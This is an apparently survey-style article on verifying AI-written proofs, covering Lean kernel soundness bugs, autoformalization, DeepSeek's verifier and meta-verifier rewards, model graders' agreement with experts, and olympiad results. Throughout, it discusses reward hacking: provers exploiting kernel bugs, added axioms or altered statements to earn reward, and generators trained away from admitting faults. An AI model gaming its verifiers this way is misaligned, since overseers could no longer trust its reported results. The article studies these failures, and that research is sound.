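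Code that compiles may still prove nothing of interest. Lean accepts `sorry` with only a warning, and an author can simply assume the conclusion:

```lean
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem surprise : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
```

The kernel accepts this because `shortcut` is now an axiom, and the theorem does follow from the axioms. The command `#print axioms surprise` lists `shortcut`. It also shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`, even through a lemma. The tactic `native_decide` is a milder case, in which Lean proves a claim by running compiled code, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

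A developer who automatically rewards an AI prover needs a stricter check, because the prover may control the whole file and could change the theorem. Lean's Comparator tool takes a challenge file with the trusted statement, a solution file with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. It checks that the solution proves the trusted statement using only those axioms, and it can also run a second kernel.

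### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but it contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it.

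In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, traces the error to inductive types, which define a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. A tree, for example, might be a node with a list of smaller trees, so the tree type appears inside the list type in its own definition. To handle this nesting, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. If the containing type had a parameter that none of its building rules mentioned, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A malformed expression there could produce a proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, the bug could be used to "prove" anything.

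An ordinary Lean file could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source code checks the same expressions. The exploit needed a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions straight to the kernel. But two of the usual defences failed. Lean (2026) warned in its release notes that the exploit worked even under Comparator. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, the vulnerability entry for the bug, adds that the proof of False used no axioms, so listing its axioms would not have revealed the problem.

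Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later and released a patched version that day.

Nanoda had a different bug from the kernel's, a missing check on another kind of expression, which its developer had fixed the week before. The Collatz proof had an expression that the older version of nanoda wrongly accepted in the spot that Lean's kernel ignored. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, because a false proof has to exploit a different bug in each one, but that users have to keep them all up to date.

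Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and in this case the checker had failed too. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was searching for bugs deliberately, so Paulson may still be right about errors that arise by accident. In training, though, deliberate exploits are the bigger concern, because a proof that exploits a bug would earn the same reward as a valid one.

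Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a bug in Lean's text handling made a nonsensical proof look as if it had been checked.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that version 4.35.0 includes four besides the official one, and that the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through all of them. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The guarantee still depends on the official kernel, which checked the proof, and on the software that compiles and runs con-leche, which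 could have bugs. To reduce the risk from such bugs, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The external checkers cannot yet handle the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By December, he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

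Even a perfect kernel cannot detect a wrong statement. *The Footprint Moved*, published on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. Two files had to be repaired because they no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Six kernel checks then accepted all 26, but 13 of the site's descriptions had claimed more than the files proved.

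### Translating a problem into Lean

When a formal statement comes from autoformalization, it may be wrong, and how much the mistakes matter depends on the use.

Mistranslated problems matter little in training, because a prover can still practise on them, as AlphaProof did. Given Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a prover could earn its reward by finding the counterexample with zeros. That would be reasonable practice in checking extreme cases, but it would not answer Fermat's question.

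Researchers often measure translators by compile rate, the share of their output that Lean accepts as well formed. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) explains that a statement can compile and still mean something different from the original. Another common test uses Lean tactics to prove that a translation is equivalent to a reference version, but it can reject correct statements that formulate the theorem differently. SHADOWBENCH instead tests each statement against a set of auxiliary theorems. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) links parts of the original text to parts of the code and labels each link as faithful or not, so that a reviewer can see where a translation went wrong.

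A written proof can also differ from its Lean version. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, people usually count it as a success if the code compiles, even though the AI may have changed the argument to make it compile. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. A valid Lean proof still proves the theorem if the formal statement is faithful. But when the two proofs differ, the Lean check doesn't show whether the written reasoning is correct, which is a drawback for anyone hoping to use formal checks to teach models to reason well in words.

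Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary problems.

### From an English question to a Lean proof

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that starts with a question in ordinary language and does the translation itself. It connects existing models, each with a separate job, and involves no new training.

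| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Reasoner | Solves the problem in words and commits to an answer |
| Formaliser | Writes a Lean statement that asserts this answer |
| Statement judge | Decides whether the statement matches the question and the answer |
| Prover | Turns the written solution into a Lean proof |
| Lean check | Accepts or rejects the proof |
| Error judge | Decides whether a failure lies in the mathematics or the code |

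Language models perform every role except the Lean check, and a single model serves as both judges. When the statement judge rejects a statement, the formaliser writes another. When Lean rejects a proof, the error judge sends the work back either to the prover for repair or to the reasoner for a new solution. The Lean check includes SafeVerify, a program that rejects a proof if it changes the agreed statement or contains `sorry`, a new axiom or `native_decide`.

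One problem from the 2026 AIME illustrates the loop. It asks how many functions π from the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} onto itself return every element to itself after six applications (π⁶ = identity). The reasoner miscounted the problem's nested brackets and solved it for π⁷. No rearrangement of six objects first returns to its starting position after seven applications, so the reasoner concluded that only the function that moves nothing qualifies, and answered 1.

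The formaliser, which works from the original question and the proposed answer, wrote that exactly one function satisfies the condition for π⁶. This claim is false, but the statement judge was right to accept it. The judge is instructed to ignore whether the answer is correct and decide only whether the statement expresses it, because Lean will test the claim itself. The prover followed the reasoner's solution and wrote a proof about π⁷, which could not pass the check because the accepted theorem was about π⁶.

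The error judge traced the failure to the mathematics. On its next attempt, the reasoner read the condition correctly. It counted the rearrangements by the lengths of their cycles, which must all be 1, 2, 3 or 6, and got 396. The statement judge accepted the new translation, and Lean accepted the proof.

With this loop, K2-Horizon-7B, a reasoner with 7 billion parameters, went from 74% to 100% on 93 problems from three contests. It also solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO, after an average of 5.7 rounds of correction. Feedback mattered most on the hardest problems. When Leang and colleagues replaced it with independent attempts, the system still solved 29 of the 30 AIME problems but only one of the six from the IMO. The gains take a lot of test-time compute. The pipeline allows up to 32 solutions per problem, 512 statements per answer and 4,096 proofs per statement, while the reasoner's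 74% comes from single attempts.

In the IMO runs, too, some written solutions did not fully match their Lean proofs, which is the gap that Bastounis and colleagues describe. Leang and colleagues therefore added a final judge to compare the two and send incomplete solutions back.

Forbidden constructs and other rule breaches, which SafeVerify checks for, accounted for 27% of the main prover's failed rounds on the 2026 AIME. These breaches were not necessarily attempts to cheat, since the forbidden `native_decide`, for example, is a legitimate tactic in other settings.

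### What happened without the statement judge

Leang and colleagues measured what the statement judge contributes by removing it and letting the pipeline accept the first statement that compiled. They tested both versions on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME.

| Version | Problems with a verified proof | Verified proof and right answer | Share of verified proofs with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
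| With the statement judge | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Without it | 36.7% | 20.0% | 45.5% |

Without the judge, Lean verified proofs for 11 problems, compared with 19 for the full pipeline, and 5 of the 11 proofs came with wrong answers. Those five proofs were valid, but the formal statements they proved did not match the original problems. Three statements were weaker than the original or had the answer built in, one left out an essential part, and one got the geometry wrong. The total probably fell because many unfaithful statements are false and have no proof. Both versions used less compute than the main experiments, which may be why even the full pipeline's total was low.

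The sample is small, and the last column probably undercounts false proofs. It counts a proof as false only if the answer is wrong, so a proof whose statement assumed the right answer would count as a success. Lean accepted about two thirds of the formaliser's statements as well formed, but the judge then rejected two thirds of those.

### Judging a translation instead of a proof

A formal pipeline that starts from ordinary language still depends on a learned verifier to check the translation into a formal statement. Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft" certificate because it is exact about the formal statement, but its relevance to the original problem depends on how faithful the translation is.

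Repeated sampling gives the judge more chances to accept an unfaithful statement. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one unfaithful statement in a hundred, and the formaliser produces only unfaithful ones. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one within 512 tries is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or about 99%. Lean will reject any attempted proof of that statement if it is false, but can accept a proof if the statement is true and merely weaker than the original problem.

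Judging a translation is probably still easier than judging a proof. The statement is often short even when the proof is long. Fermat's Last Theorem takes about two lines to state, compared with 13 million lines for Anthropic's whole project. A judge can compare the statement with the question phrase by phrase without knowing whether the claim is true, whereas a judge of a written proof has to follow every step, because one false step can ruin the argument. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes the same division of labour for measuring translators, with Lean handling the formal part exactly and judges and reviewers needed only for the meaning.

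In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026), a mathematician who had little programming experience, reports that about ten hours of classes were enough to check confidently that research papers had correct Lean versions. Provers can also help with this checking. A prover trying to disprove Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem would immediately find the counterexamples that use zero, and a prover can test a new definition by deriving facts that ought to follow from it.

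The advantage shrinks when a statement needs new definitions, as the Hodge conjecture does, because the judge must then read thousands of lines. Magenta's statement judge has so far worked on contest problems, which rarely need new definitions. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, notes that earlier work on measuring faithfulness also focused on olympiad and undergraduate problems and did not test whether definitions matched.

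## Can a model be trained to grade proofs, including its own, in ordinary language?

DeepSeek's report on its DeepSeekMath-V2 model is the most detailed public account of how to train a model to grade written proofs. Shao and colleagues trained the model to grade without a reference solution, because open problems have none.

### Learning from expert marks

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of the maths website Art of Problem Solving. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for these problems. Its first drafts were short and full of errors, so the developers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then marked a random sample of the proofs.

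| Mark | What the proof looks like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall, with minor errors or missing details |
| 0 | Fatal errors or severe gaps |

The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of the faults it finds, and ends with a mark. If the verifier's mark is s′ and the expert's mark is s, the score reward is

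R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

If an expert marked a proof 0, a verifier that gives it 0.5 receives a reward of 0.5, and one that gives it 1 receives 0. This reward is multiplied by a format reward of 0 or 1, so an analysis without a readable mark also receives 0.

This reward has a loophole because an analysis can reach the right score for a false reason. For example, an expert would give 0 to a proof that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) never simplifies if the proof only tests n up to 100. One analysis might give 0 because a hundred cases do not settle the rest. Another might give 0 on the false grounds that the fraction simplifies at n = 7, where it is 151/101, which is already in lowest terms. Both earn the full reward, but the second would mislead anyone who tried to repair the proof.

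### Checking the faults that a verifier reports

Meta-verification closes the loophole by checking whether the reported faults are real and justify the mark. Shao and colleagues asked experts to rate the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. They then trained the verifier further with a new reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Here R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The analysis with the imaginary fault at n = 7 now scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

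The meta-verifier is instructed to mark an analysis down for reporting faults that don't exist, but not for missing real ones. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. An analysis that reports no faults counts as reasonable even when the proof has obvious ones. A missed fault therefore lowers the verifier's reward only through R_score, which depends on the mark the verifier gives the proof.

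The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to score well with it. Part of the rise could come from habits that raise the ratings without improving the analyses.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that rewarding good reasons helps. The team trained two versions of a verifier with 35 billion parameters, one rewarded only for the right verdict and one also rewarded for its reasons. Their meta-verifier had an easier and broader job than DeepSeek's, because it compared each analysis with an expert's annotations and could identify errors the verifier had missed. On 94 test proofs, the version rewarded only for verdicts rejected 67% of the flawed proofs, and the version also rewarded for reasons rejected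 72%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. With so few test proofs, the improvement amounts to only a few verdicts.

### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

Shao and colleagues call the model that writes proofs the generator. It starts as a copy of the verifier and then trains with the verifier's score as its reward. Before any training in self-assessment, a generator asked to write a proof and analyse it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could still fix flaws that the verifier pointed out.

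*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports two recurring errors in model graders that may help explain this. Sometimes a grader repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. At other times it supplies the missing argument itself and doesn't report the gap. Both seem especially likely when the grader has just written the proof and already has the intended argument available.

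It is less clear that models generally favour their own proofs when they grade them separately. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.4 points too high on a seven-point scale. It overmarked DeepSeek-R1's proofs by 0.45 points and those of OpenAI's o3 by almost nothing. But o3 marked its own proofs slightly too low. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for proof quality and found almost no preference for a grader's own model family.

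DeepSeek's remedy was to make honest self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof Y, then an analysis Z in the verifier's format, ending with its own mark s′. The verifier marks the proof s and also rates the analysis. The reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Z = R_score × R_meta

R_Y is the verifier's mark s, and R_score is again 1 − |s′ − s|. The table assumes correct format and a meta-verification rating of 1.

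| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A wrong proof earns 0.24 if the generator marks it wrong and nothing if the generator marks it correct. A correct proof that the generator marks correct earns 1, so fixing a fault earns much more than reporting it. The best strategy is therefore to look for faults, fix as many as possible, and report the rest. The generator's instructions state this marking scheme.

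The self-assessment term also lets the generator learn to assess itself on problems it cannot yet solve. When all 16 attempts in a group fail, the proof mark alone gives the model nothing to learn from. But if its self-assessments correctly report the faults in four of them, those four earn 0.24 and the other twelve earn 0. Under the advantage formula in DeepSeek-R1, which divides by the standard deviation, those four would get an advantage of +1.73, the same as four correct proofs would get in a group of 16 rewarded only as right or wrong.

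The whole formula depends on the verifier's mark. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof 1, a generator that marks its own proof 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that calls it correct gets 1. Training then discourages the generator from admitting faults that the verifier misses.

### Replacing the experts' labels

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, so the verifier needs new examples of them. Subtler errors also make proofs slower for experts to mark. Shao and colleagues first sped up the marking by showing experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof, and then automated it.

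For every new proof, the verifier writes many independent analyses. When one reports a fault, the model runs several meta-verifications, and a majority of them must confirm the fault for the analysis to count as valid. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark are valid, that mark becomes the proof's label. If no fault is confirmed in any analysis, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

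Suppose the verifier analyses a proof ten times, and seven analyses find no errors while three report a fatal one. If meta-verification confirms two of the three and the threshold is two, the proof is labelled 0, even though most of the analyses approved it. This rule makes sense because one real fatal error invalidates a proof, and because confirming an error that has already been pointed out is easier than finding it.

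Repeating the analysis helps only with errors that the verifier can sometimes detect. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of catching an error, 64 independent analyses will all miss it about once in 850 cases. If the verifier can never detect a proof's error, the proof gets a label of 1 however many analyses are run, and becomes an example of a good proof.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues say that in quality checks the labels agreed well with experts, but they give no figure. The verifier and meta-verifier had still learned from expert marks in the earlier rounds.

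Labels can also come from Lean, which *LeanPRM* (2026) used to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. It then trained verifiers on those labels. Once trained, the verifiers read ordinary language and do not need Lean. They beat verifiers trained on PRM800K, a collection of human judgements about steps in maths solutions, on four of five benchmarks. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of Lean's labels, because the training proofs also differed and nobody trained a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model.

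### Revising proofs of the 2024 shortlist problems

DeepSeek tested the generator's self-assessment on the 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO. Each response was limited to 128,000 tokens, and on hard problems the generator often detected that its proof was invalid but ran out of tokens before it could repair it. Shao and colleagues therefore gave the model its previous proof and self-analysis and asked for a revision. They did 32 independent runs on each problem, stopping each run when the generator gave its proof full marks or had made eight attempts.

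The generator used its own assessments to revise its proofs, and the average mark of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. When it used its own marks to pick its best proof for each problem, the chosen proofs scored well above the average run.

But DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, by majority vote over 32 analyses, and DeepSeek had trained the generator to predict that verifier's marks and to earn high ones. If both models missed the same error, the experiment would count the flawed proof as an improvement. The same weakness affects a comparison in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 contest-style problems.

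Stronger evidence comes from a larger search on three contests, where mathematicians marked the proofs and judged the results on two contests worthy of a gold medal. The search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, using the checks that reported faults, and stopped when a proof passed all 64. The solutions that the mathematicians accepted in full had passed all 64 checks. On most of the remaining problems, the generator identified real faults in its own proofs. The three contests had only 24 problems in total, but the model's judgments agreed with those of human markers, so this evidence does not rely on DeepSeek's verifier to confirm its own judgments.

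### How NVIDIA changed the recipe

NVIDIA used many of the same ideas to prepare its Nemotron 3 Ultra model for the 2026 IMO, where the system reached the gold-medal threshold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two specialist models built from the general version of Nemotron.

The first specialist learned by imitating the work of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which attempted 15,879 difficult problems and revised unsuccessful proofs for up to three rounds. After filtering, the training set contained 414,890 worked examples of four kinds.

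| What the example shows | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 | 14% |
| Revising a proof after criticism | 67,971 | 16% |
| Verifying a proof | 236,360 | 57% |
| Checking a verification | 52,016 | 13% |

Seven in ten examples therefore train the model to judge proofs. Most of the verification examples would otherwise have been about bad proofs, so the developers kept every valid example with a mark of 0.5 or 1 but only a sample of those with a mark of 0.

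Moshkov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the second specialist to write proofs. They followed DeepSeek's reward but set the weight of the proof to 1 and the weight of the self-analysis to 0, so a wrong proof gets no reward even if the self-analysis identifies the error. They did not run a matched comparison that kept the self-analysis reward, so their choice is not evidence that this reward failed.

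Two features of NVIDIA's setup make the loss smaller. First, the developers trained on 9,597 problems that Nemotron solved in one, two or three out of four attempts, and they replaced groups with no differences in reward, as *DAPO* does. A model could still learn something from DeepSeek's honesty bonus when every attempt in a group fails, but these choices made such groups matter less. Second, the finished system gets its criticism from a panel of verifiers, so it does not depend on each proof's own self-analysis.

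### How often do model graders agree with experts?

How well a model grades proofs depends heavily on the help it gets. Ma and colleagues built ProofBench from 145 contest problems and 435 AI-written proofs, which experts marked from 0 to 7. When two experts marked the same proof, they came within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. OpenAI's o3 came within a point of the experts' mark 76.5% of the time when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme, but only 49.5% of the time with neither.

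Without the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 gave proofs almost a full point too much on average. It overmarked the worst proofs most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an extra 1.7. This bias is awkward for training because a policy's early attempts at hard problems are mostly this weak. Even with the solution and scheme, asking o3 to criticise and reconsider its own marking only reduced its average error from 1.11 to 1.06 points.

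Planted errors produced a similar pattern. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the score by a known number of points. They measured agreement on 48 such proofs with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

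| Grader | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 0.76 |
| Models with a reference solution and marking scheme | Below 0.70 |
| Models with only the problem and the proof | 0.53 at most |

Grading is easier when the model only has to pass or fail a proof and has a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared five models on 200 olympiad proofs. Four of them matched the human decision 84% to 88% of the time, while a grader that failed every proof would have matched it 71.5% of the time. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at about a hundredth of the cost, or $0.0016 per proof, which matters when training needs many thousands of verdicts.

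DeepSeek's verifier, like any grader of new mathematics, has to work without a reference. Naik and colleagues tested six models without one, using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A grader that passes everything scores 50%. The models averaged between 77% and 88% on olympiad-level proofs. Changing the grading instructions alone could cut GPT-5.2's score by 27%, mostly because a strict step-by-step format led it to reject correct proofs.

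Models differ more on more advanced mathematics. Kong and colleagues collected 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and experts marked the errors. The last column counts a rejection only if the grader's reasons also agreed with the experts'.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
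| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. Meta-verification is meant to fix this problem, which therefore also occurs in models that weren't trained with DeepSeek's first reward. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

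Leniency also varies by field. Gonzalez and colleagues had experts spend more than 1,000 hours marking AI-written proofs of 272 university-level problems. Even the best grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed. Several graders were far too lenient in combinatorics, but some were stricter than the experts in complex analysis, where mathematicians accept standard steps without a written derivation. Using a verifier as a reward could train a policy to write sloppy arguments in one field and needless detail in another.

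A model that writes proofs well may still grade them poorly. On doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found that a model's success at proving correlated strongly with its rate of rejecting flawed proofs (0.78) but only weakly with its overall grading performance (0.21), because some strong provers also rejected many valid proofs. This fits DeepSeek's choice to train grading as a separate skill.

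### Does training teach more than strictness?

A model can seem to grade proofs better just by rejecting more of them. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to predict human verdicts on proofs. Training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54% on a separate set of contest proofs, but stricter instructions had raised it to 58% without any training.

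Mahdavi and colleagues then tested the trained grader on 19 hard problems with known answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Of the solutions it accepted, 63% had the right answer, compared with 60% before training, a difference small enough to be noise. It also accepted far fewer of the right solutions than before. They suspect that the model had learned to be stricter and to notice missing justifications, but had not become much better at checking the mathematics.

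The labels may be partly to blame. Human markers were only about 90% accurate on the proofs used for training, and superficial cues helped predict the grades in the test set from the same collection. A rule that failed proofs for any problem containing the word "triangle", and otherwise passed proofs that used a line of three dashes as a divider, was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. Models often got geometry wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often used the dashes.

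Kong and colleagues got more encouraging results with the verifier they trained. They added one component at a time and measured both kinds of error on the same 94 proofs.

| Version of the verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
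| With more expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs as extra correct examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting only if eight out of eight readings agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The first steps mostly made the verifier stricter, because most of the expert-marked proofs were flawed, which encouraged it to reject too many proofs. The developers then used the experts' corrections to repair about 1,200 flawed proofs and added these as correct examples. The verifier became better than the original at both accepting valid proofs and rejecting flawed ones, which strictness alone cannot explain. It also beat GPT-5.5, which accepted 63% of the valid proofs and rejected 80% of the flawed ones. The test proofs were new to the verifier, although it may have trained on other proofs of the same problems.

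### When correct proofs are rare

A grader's error rates matter most on hard problems, because few of the attempts are correct. On the 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid ones and 27% of the flawed ones. At those rates, if half of a policy's attempts were valid, about three quarters of the accepted proofs would be correct. If only one attempt in twenty were valid, about 14% of the accepted proofs would be correct, and most of the rewards would go to wrong proofs.

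Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 attempts at two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA olympiad. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 accepted seven, so its accuracy was about 85% even though every proof it approved was invalid. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five readings fixed the problem.

Requiring unanimity is a stricter remedy. When Grayzel accepted a proof only if three cheap models all passed it, 85.5% of the accepted proofs were correct, compared with 74.4% under majority voting. Moshkov and colleagues went further and measured the downside on 300 difficult proofs from their own search. A jury of three outside models supplied the reference verdicts, so their results are rates of disagreement with other models, not with people.

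| Verifiers and rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General Nemotron, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation specialist, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The unanimous panel accepts almost no flawed proofs, but it rejects four out of five correct ones. NVIDIA accepted this tradeoff because passing a flawed proof does more harm during a search than rejecting a correct one. A flawed proof that passes can end the search on a problem, while a correct proof that fails usually stays in the pool for revision and can still become the final submission. As a training reward, the same rule would leave many groups with no successes.

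Requiring unanimity works only if the graders make different mistakes. NVIDIA's panel accepted 25 of the 300 proofs, and the jury gave one of them 0 points. That proof relied on a false symmetry, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. The three Nemotron models had given it full marks in all 24 readings.

On the 2026 IMO, the official human markers gave the solutions from NVIDIA's system 30 points out of 42, while NVIDIA's own verifiers and the outside jury of models both gave them roughly 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave the proofs more credit than the official markers, who awarded one point each.

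## What did the two approaches achieve at mathematical olympiads?

Systems using formal verification were the first to reach medal level at the IMO, in 2024. A year later, models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language scored higher in far less time, and in 2026 systems of both kinds solved all six problems. The scores are hard to compare because the graders, time limits and amount of computing differed between entries.

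### 2024: one point short of gold

Google DeepMind tried two systems on the 2024 olympiad problems. AlphaProof worked in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2, which took the geometry problem, combines a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. People translated all six problems into formal language by hand. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the systems solved four problems perfectly and earned 28 points out of 42. The gold threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, marked the solutions with Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee.

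After receiving the translated problem, AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds to prove that two angles in a figure add up to 180°. Its language model proposed an extra point that forms a right angle with two corners of the triangle. That point creates several pairs of similar triangles, which helped complete the proof.

The other solutions took up to three days, while contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. AlphaProof used the time to train on variants of the contest problems. It solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems, and combinatorics was also its weakest subject in Hubert and colleagues' larger tests.

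### 2025: gold in ordinary language

The next year, Google and OpenAI used language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in words. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google's entry, and Willison's post *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* includes OpenAI's statements. Two other companies still used Lean, the startup Harmonic in its system Aristotle (*Aristotle*, 2025) and ByteDance Seed (2025) in the first version of Seed-Prover.

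| System | Language of the proofs | Result | Who or what checked it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think | Ordinary language | 35 points | IMO coordinators | Contest time |
| OpenAI's experimental model | Ordinary language | 35 points | Three former IMO medallists | Contest time |
| Seed-Prover | Lean, plus a geometry program | 30 points | The IMO | Three days |
| Aristotle | Lean, plus a geometry program | Five problems solved | Lean and the geometry program | – |

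A score of 35 was just enough for gold. Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth.

Google disclosed a little about its method, and OpenAI disclosed less. Google's model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. Google trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of high-quality solutions, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. His colleague Noam Brown said that the company had new techniques for hard-to-verify tasks, and that the model thought for hours without tools. In a post quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Brown added that OpenAI had collected and trained on high-quality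 maths data.

These statements don't cover what judged the proofs during training, so the results are weak evidence for any particular training method, including DeepSeek's. The results do show that a model can reach gold level without a proof assistant.

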